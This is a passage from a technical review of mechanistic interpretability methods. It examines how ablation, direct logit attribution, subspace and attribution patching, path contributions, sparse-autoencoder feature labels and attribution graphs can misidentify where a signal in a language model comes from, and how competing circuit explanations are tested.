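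Compensation, which researchers call self-repair, was less regular in a broader test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

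Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from other components. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the remainder 2% larger. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The intervention causes this part of the error, and some interventions cause more of it than others. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the stream shrank every time they set the head's output to zero and about 91% of the time when they replaced it with the head's output from another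 text.

### Opposition that was already there

Rushing and Nanda also describe a case in which no other component takes over the removed one's role. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one reads this and subtracts $0.7x$, leaving a net increase of $0.3x$. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They found sparse sets of neurons that behaved this way, but thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

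Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair after ablation is mostly the release of opposition that was active all along. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps toward the values they take on the opposite statement, instead of switching the neurons off.

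They put every intervention on a scale where a dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite version. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 4 on the true version and 2 on the false one. The halfway point is 3, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3, far beyond the −1 that matches the false version. An experimenter who meant to remove the neuron's information about truth would have strongly reversed it.

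A backup component that switches on only after a loss should stay level at first and then rise. A component with a standing connection should respond in proportion to the dose $\lambda$, so that its contribution is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}$ and $\gamma$ are constants. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more as the original signal gets weaker. Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

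The altered neurons could affect 81 downstream neurons and other directions. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases the researchers checked, possibly because moving a neuron toward its opposite value doesn't necessarily shorten the stream.

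The near-straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but other smooth curves could fit within this range. The researchers tested the four larger models on only one task, with the answer at a single token. They also chose the directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

Other findings only partly fit this account. In the experiments of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, one backup head's noising score rose from −0.36 in the intact model to +0.24 after they ablated the name movers, as a counterweight's would. Another rose from 0.05 to 0.31, which also fits, since a counterweight can start with a small positive contribution. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers hardly changed. They may always have contributed to the output, rather than only after the name movers were ablated.

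*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M. The backup response grew while copy suppression, in which certain heads lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, fell almost to zero. This looks like the release of existing suppression, though the signal that triggers the backup heads must largely be indirect, because cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response.

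When another component could do the same job, a low ablation score hides that redundancy. With a counterweight, the low score is partly right, because the component's net effect was never more than $0.3x$ even though its direct contribution was $x$. The analyst's mistake is to treat the score as the direct contribution. This mistake arises from convergence, because the component and its counterweight both feed the same logit.

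### Writing that a later layer erases

Direct logit attribution avoids intervention altogether. The model computes each token's logit by multiplying the final residual stream by a list of weights for that token. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can multiply one component's output by the same weights:

$$\text{score}_c(t) = \frac{w_t \cdot o_c}{S}.$$

Here $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, $w_t$ is the list of weights for token $t$, and $S$ is the rescaling factor, held at its value from the original run. The score measures how far the component's output points toward a token. It leaves out anything that later components do in response.

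Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a first-layer head for which that omission matters in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer. They tracked how much of the head's output remained in the stream, using the ratio $r \cdot o / \lVert o \rVert^2$, where $r$ is the stream and $o$ is the output. A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in that step wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output.

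To check that the six heads were reacting to the first head, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the information that the six heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. The six heads were reading the first head's output and writing its negative, perhaps to free space in the residual stream.

Next they looked for a prompt on which this would mislead an analyst. The head's output happens to point toward the token "bottom", so they used a sentence about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the". The model predicted "bottom", and direct logit attribution credited the head with favouring it over "top". They then replaced the head's input with activations from 300 unrelated texts, in which nothing favoured "bottom", and the head's score hardly changed. The same test strongly affected the scores of other heads that had appeared important, as expected if those heads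 were using the prompt.

The head's score correctly measures what it wrote, but doesn't show that the head helped choose "bottom". Convergence causes the misattribution, because the head and its erasers add to the same stream and only their sum reaches the output. An analyst can see every term in that sum, so adding the erasers' scores to the head's would expose much of the problem. On random training text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the head's apparent contribution on average.

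Direct logit attribution can thus overstate the role of a component whose output other components erase, while ablation can understate the role of one that has a backup. In both cases, the component has a large direct score and a small ablation score. McGrath and colleagues separate the cases with a simple model in which one component writes $x$ and a later one adds something in response. With complete erasure, the later component adds $-x$ in the normal run, and the output is 0 with or without ablation. With perfect backup, the later component adds nothing in the normal run and $x$ after the first is ablated, so the output is $x$ both times. An analyst therefore has to check what the later component does in the normal run to tell the cases apart.

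### A patch that opens an unused path

An activation vector can carry several signals, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in it. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h'$ is the activation in the other run, the patched activation is

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace of a model's activations can create an effect through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the input through to the output.

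Now patch from a run where the input is 5 into a run where it is 1:

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The patch reads the difference between the runs from the first unit, where it has no effect, and writes half of it to the second, where it does. This makes the mixed direction appear to carry the input. The intervention itself causes this error, not a shared unit mixing two signals or a backup taking over.

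Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. On the name task, certain heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this information. Earlier work had found no significant role for an MLP that lies between those heads and the name movers. The researchers used optimisation to find a direction in that MLP that would make the model choose the wrong name when patched. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP activation, which includes the direction, increased it by 8%.

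They then split the direction into a part that can affect the MLP's output and a part that cannot. Patching only the part that cannot had no effect, and patching only the part that can reduced the logit difference by just 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. Patching the whole direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's average preference, and patching only the part that could affect later computation reduced it by 127.5%.

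In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information across many units. They also point out that the splitting test can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to the third unit, which does carry the signal. By their calculation, patching only the part that can affect the output raises the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change to 5.

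That calculation depends on whether each part is rescaled to length 1 before patching. Makelov and colleagues do rescale, and Wu and colleagues expect this to make the loss larger. But the rescaled part of the third unit's direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$. The test therefore doesn't reject the third unit, and it doesn't expose the mixed direction either, because the rescaled part of that direction is the same. So the toy network is a poor place to try out the test, though not for the reason Wu and colleagues give.

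Their second objection concerns the GPT-2 experiment. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on another model, comparable figures were around 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often share one signal, and each may be too weak to change the answer alone. Either way, the direction is a poor candidate for the source of the position signal. An analyst who looked only at the 46.7% would credit an MLP that the model barely uses to track position.

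Whether "illusion" is the right word is harder to settle. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the toy network, a different choice of axes would make the mixed direction look like the real carrier. Objecting that the patched state is unnatural doesn't help, because patching the real carrier gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. Their case is stronger in GPT-2, where a similar change of axes would have to combine activations from separate components. For attribution, the practical check is whether the path also carries the signal without patching.

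### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Running the model again for every component is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient in the run that they would patch:

$$\Delta Y \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ is the component's activation in that run and $a'$ is its activation in the other run. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

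Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, a - 2)$, with $a = 3$ in the clean run and $a = 0$ in the corrupted run. Its outputs are 1 and 0. The gradient in the clean run is 1, so attribution patching predicts that noising will lower the output by 3, but the actual drop is 1. The gradient in the corrupted run is 0, so the method predicts that denoising will have no effect, but it raises the output by 1.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) refers to this kind of mismatch between regions of activation and to a second problem, cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 through one path and lowers it by 4 through another, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient estimates the first effect as 4 instead of 5, the estimated total is 0 and the component drops out of the ranking.

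The unit's nonlinear response and the cancelling paths are properties of the network, but the error comes from using a gradient in place of an actual intervention. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a second-order correction that accounts for how the gradient changes. Another method, Guided-AP, uses a few exact patches to model the errors in the estimates, then corrects the remaining estimates. Exact patching can check the results of either method, but interactions and compensation affect exact patches too.

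### Following whole paths

A component's total effect can be small because it does little or because its strong effects cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, introduced a way to tell these apart. They extend integrated gradients from inputs to whole paths. For a path that runs from input $x_i$ through units $u_1, \dots, u_m$ to output $y$, the contribution is

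$$C = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial u_m} \cdots \frac{\partial u_2}{\partial u_1}\,\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x_i')\,d\alpha,$$

where $x_i'$ and $\alpha$ have the same meaning as in integrated gradients. Path contributions are also complete, so they add up to the total change in output.

One of their examples is a network whose output is $a + b - ab$. Inputs $a$ and $b$ each reach the output directly and through a unit $c$, which computes $ab$ and is subtracted from the output. If $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, the output is 3. The table compares path contributions with path patching, which replaces the value travelling along one path with its baseline value, here zero, and leaves the other paths unchanged.

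| Path | Path contribution | Effect of patching the path |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ to the output | −1 | −1 |
| $a$ through $c$ | 1 | 2 |
| $b$ through $c$ | 1 | 2 |
| $b$ to the output | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

The two paths from $a$ each have an effect, but these effects cancel, so the total contribution of $a$ is 0. Path patching counts the product $ab$ twice, because blocking either input to $c$ removes the whole product. Path contributions divide the product equally, as Shapley values do. Both the cancellation and the double counting occur because the paths meet at $c$ and at the output.

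The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so the researchers wrote a search algorithm that finds the strongest paths without listing the rest. It groups paths by their first units, calculates the most that any path in each group could contribute, and explores the group with the highest maximum first. On a laptop it handled a network with 12 hidden layers and about $10^{28}$ paths, but it isn't guaranteed to be fast on every network.

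In a small classifier of handwritten digits, one unit was very active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". Its effects passed through 16,384 paths in the next two layers. Many of those paths were strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled, so a score for the unit alone would have made it look unimportant.

Path contributions still can't replace an intervention. In the example above, $a$ has a total contribution of 0, yet setting it to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 2. Each input's path contributions sum to its integrated-gradients score, so the sum also depends on the choice of baseline. Liu and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina. Applying it to a language model would also require following paths through attention, where the activations determine how strongly one position affects another.

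## Do attribution graphs trace signals to their real origins?

Attribution graphs trace signals through features rather than single units, because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Each node usually stands for a feature with a short label, such as "Michael Jordan", and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another on a particular prompt. The graph can still be wrong about a signal's source, because a label may describe only one of the things that activate a feature, or the arrows may show a path that the signal doesn't take in the original model.

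### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses an activation vector $h$ as a combination of features. It computes a list of feature activations $f$ and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training brings $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while penalising active features, so only a few of the many features are active at once.

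A transcoder has almost the same form as an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to follow features through MLPs, whose nonlinear steps make this hard with an autoencoder. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that predicting outputs also adds a risk, because a transcoder imitates a computation and can get the right outputs by a different mechanism from the MLP's. An autoencoder describes what the activations contain, and an awkward description can still be valid.

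### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features without names. The procedure in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) searches a large body of text, for instance 10 million tokens, for the passages that activate each feature most strongly. A language model then writes a description of the feature from those passages.

Suppose a feature responds equally strongly to recipes and laboratory procedures, and the text contains nine times as many recipes. About 18 of the 20 strongest examples will be recipes, and the label will probably be "cooking instructions". When someone asks the model how to synthesise a chemical, the feature activates and the graph shows "cooking instructions" as a step toward the answer. The signal is real, but the label gives the wrong source. If the analyst relies on the label alone, all three conditions for the referred-pain error hold.

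The more common cause of a feature's activation doesn't always determine its label. If laboratory procedures activated the feature slightly more strongly, they could fill the list of top examples despite being rare. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a feature that was active on "Michael Jordan" but responded more strongly to the word "synergy". They grouped it with the other Michael Jordan features because they could see which prompt had activated it. A label based only on its strongest examples might have put "synergy" into an explanation of a basketball question.

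Ameisen and colleagues could check some of their labels thoroughly because they studied two-digit addition, where they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 possible problems. They had thought, from text examples alone, that one feature represented sums ending in 5. The plots showed that it detected when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. They had also struggled to tell whether some features responded only to certain numbers or just seemed to because those numbers were common in the text.

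Few subjects allow such a complete check, but a handful of well-chosen prompts can help. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B that peaked on "is" in a question about a state capital. On other prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital". They concluded that it promotes "capital" as the next word. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes giving a feature several descriptions. The method samples texts from a range of high activation levels, clusters them by meaning and labels each cluster. A feature like the one for recipes and laboratory procedures could then get both labels.

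### "Reasoning" features that respond to a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often features labelled "reasoning" respond to words that usually accompany reasoning, even when the reasoning is absent. They found the features by a common method, comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text, and took the 100 with the largest standardised difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the combination.

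For the features that didn't respond, a language model looked for counterexamples. It wrote texts that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and reworded real reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature. No feature passed all the tests.

A simplified calculation shows why sparse features might favour such cues. Suppose that "wait" adds 3 to one direction whenever it appears in reasoning, and that the reasoning itself adds or subtracts 1 in each of nine other directions, in a pattern that varies from text to text. Both parts have length 3, since $\sqrt{9 \times 1^2} = 3$. Now give each direction its own feature and choose the feature values $z$ that minimise

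$$\lVert h - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The best choice shrinks every value toward zero by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, the cue's value becomes 2 and the other nine become 0. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but they assume that the features already match the true directions and do not analyze the training that produces the features.

A feature could respond both to "therefore" and to an argument without it, so the injection results don't show that these features detect only words. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its largest response to any of several kinds of insertion, which makes a response easier to find. They chose the features by contrast rather than by reading their top examples, so the percentages are not an error rate for automatic labels.

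Other studies give partial evidence about those labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined cases in which a model's description of a feature disagreed with the existing label, and traced 43.5% of them to a poor label. This figure covers only disagreements, so it doesn't show how many labels are wrong overall. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tested a feature whose strongest examples were mostly statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Strongly suppressing the feature made Qwen3-1.7B produce fewer such disclaimers, as the label predicts, but so did strongly amplifying it. The examples showed when the feature was active but not how it affected the output.

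### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They began by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

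$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^k.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Putting these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model.

To study one prompt, the researchers run the original model on it and record the model's attention weights and the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream. They then hold these values fixed. With fixed attention weights, each head's output is linear in its input.

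The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so at each layer and token position the researchers add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. The result is a local replacement model, which gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt being studied.

An arrow from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

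$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly the directions that $s$ writes, after passing through the residual stream and the frozen attention, match the direction that $t$ reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "basketball" feature, and a "sport" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2. They contribute 2 and 0.6. If error nodes contribute another 0.4, the "basketball" feature receives a total of 3 before its threshold applies.

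The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale the arrows entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $M$ is the table of these values, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 arrows. Because the calculation ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel both count as influential. The researchers finally group similar features by hand into "supernodes", such as one for Michael Jordan.

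### An exact account of a different route

Inside the local replacement model, the contributions are exact. The weights of the arrows entering a feature add up to its input, and computing them requires no intervention that a backup component could respond to. But the error nodes make the output match the original model's regardless of what the transcoder has learned, so the match isn't evidence that the original model computes its answer in the same way.

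Olah shows how the two can diverge in a toy example. The original network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned the same method. Olah then made one particular input, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this whole pattern and produced the whole answer. The original network had nothing of the kind, but one active feature costs less under the sparsity penalty than three. Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network's output changes when its input changes slightly. (Olah describes these results as preliminary.)

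*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) checked for such a match in three sizes of Gemma 3, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simple alternative that keeps only some of the MLP's own neurons.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built two-layer network. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and outputs whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer compares the members of each pair, and its second layer checks that both pairs differ. The transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer that wrote the final answer directly. An attribution graph based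 on this transcoder would trace the answer to the right inputs but omit the step that combined the two comparisons.

According to the forum version of the paper, training favours this shortcut because the sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 4. Writing to more layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature in a later layer.

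The researchers then studied a real model, Gemma-2-2B, as it continued a well-known software licence with the word "sell". Transcoders trained separately for each layer revealed a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. This feature activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing it changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching feature, and its graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence.

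The steering result is good evidence that the verb feature is real, since steering also worked on a licence the researchers had made up. It doesn't show which graph is right about the memorised text. The researchers acknowledge that the per-layer transcoders might have added an intermediate step that isn't in the model, and a commenter on the forum objected that one missing feature is weak evidence. But across a wider set of prompts, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the per-layer graphs were spread evenly across layers, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

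Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder case. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer graph collapsed this chain into a shorter path. They regard shorter paths as a major advantage of the method, but acknowledge that the graph misrepresents the original model if that model contains the chain.

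### How well the replacement matches the model

Without error nodes or frozen attention, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. But Barez and colleagues caution that the model was small and the prompts were short passages like those in the transcoder's training data. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), the performance of image models stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position.

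For graphs that include error nodes, researchers use two other scores. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features. The completeness score is the share of arrows entering each node that do not come from error nodes, weighted by that node's influence on the output. Completeness is usually higher because it still counts the explained part of a node's input when the rest comes from error nodes. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for a per-layer graph. Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness with transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These transcoders also explained 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

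These scores measure how much of a graph avoids error nodes, not whether its features follow the same steps as the original model. The transcoder that skipped a step in the hand-built network made no reconstruction errors, so its graphs would have no error nodes to lower either score.

Error nodes at least mark where an explanation is missing. They have arrows leaving them but none entering, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

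### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs that freeze attention don't explain why the model attended where it did. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at the word "Aunt". Certain attention heads find earlier occurrences of the same word and copy what came next, so the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally", but omits the matching word "Aunt" that directed attention there.

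The omission matters more in a multiple-choice question. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to features for the tokens after "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues searched separately and found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. From the graph alone, an analyst could conclude that the model picked a letter regardless of the date.

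*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out how features change attention patterns. A low score therefore doesn't show that a word was unimportant. For the invented acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed almost no influence from the word "National", but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly worked by directing attention.

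*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) addresses the related problem of finding the attention heads that carry a given arrow. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of an arrow's strength in a model trained to use sparse attention, compared with more than 40 heads in an ordinary model. The extra training makes these heads easier to find, but it also changes the model being studied.

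Graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can help explain an answer. Haiku has features that produce "can't answer" responses, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku outputs false facts about an unfamiliar person, the main reason may be that the "can't answer" features did not activate. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up person, "Michael Batkin".

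### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers test it by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features responded. The size of the response had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph.

This is weaker support than it appears. The researchers kept attention frozen during the tests, and they point out that direct arrows are then "nearly forced to be confirmed". If a graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will suppress B almost by construction, so only the effect on C tests the explanation. The correlation includes both direct pairs, like A and B, and indirect pairs, like A and C.

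They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Tests of particular explanations mostly agreed with the graphs. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path, left the path for size mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the output was 91. These results support the separation of the paths better than they support any exact account of what happens within them.

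Birardi and Paulo ran a harder test by letting attention change. They sorted the features in graphs for Gemma-2-2B into labelled groups, then suppressed the groups for one answer and amplified those for another. For example, they tried to make the model answer a question about a city in one state with the capital of a different state. As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers.

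| Type of question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups clearly contain information that random features lack. But Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, searched for an effective strength when the default twentyfold amplification failed, and kept the best result. The random control also kept the best of several attempts. The rates therefore measure how often at least one intervention worked, which is an easier test than predicting the effect of a given intervention. The test also covers only the effects of the groups, not each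 arrow between them.

A feature's influence in a graph was, by itself, a poor guide to whether it could be used to redirect an answer. In a smaller comparison, Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect the answers for 49 states to Austin. They succeeded for 40 states using their automatic groups of features and for 38 using groups that people had labelled. Choosing the features with the most influence, regardless of label, worked for at most six.

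*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the method to FLUX.1, which generates images from text. Some of its tests tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph did this more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The judges didn't know which intervention had produced each image. Mazur and colleagues had built about 150 graphs and pursued those that suggested a testable explanation, so their results don't show how often a typical graph would pass such tests.

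Ameisen and colleagues had a similar freedom in their case studies. They usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation to change the answer. They describe this validation as very coarse. Their graphs predict how any one feature will affect any other. Those predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

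## How can competing source assignments be tested?

When an intervention confirms one explanation of a signal's source, a different explanation might have passed the same test. An analyst who stops at the first success therefore does not know whether other sources also fit the evidence.

Researchers can count all the competing explanations only in very small networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 with networks trained on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. They looked for circuits, meaning subsets of a network's components and connections that reproduce its behaviour on their own. A single network contained several circuits that made no errors, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the internal states of the same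 network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remained even among those that were both accurate and as small as possible.

For example, a network can determine whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true by computing "at least one, but not both" or by computing "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". The two methods give the same output on all four possible inputs but use different intermediate steps, and a network with enough units can contain both.

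### Different neurons, same answer

Larger models have too many possible circuits to list, but researchers can still test every part of a proposed circuit. When the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary, using different neurons in three smaller models.

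Each question took two steps to answer. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

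Yavuz then patched all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. (Yavuz judged this from the logits of the two answers and did not check it by generating text.)

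Separate subsets were more common when the correct answer had a smaller lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where it led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, but a simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5, patching any four neurons will change the answer, so there are 495 minimal groups, and many pairs of these groups share no neurons. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap because there are only 12 neurons.

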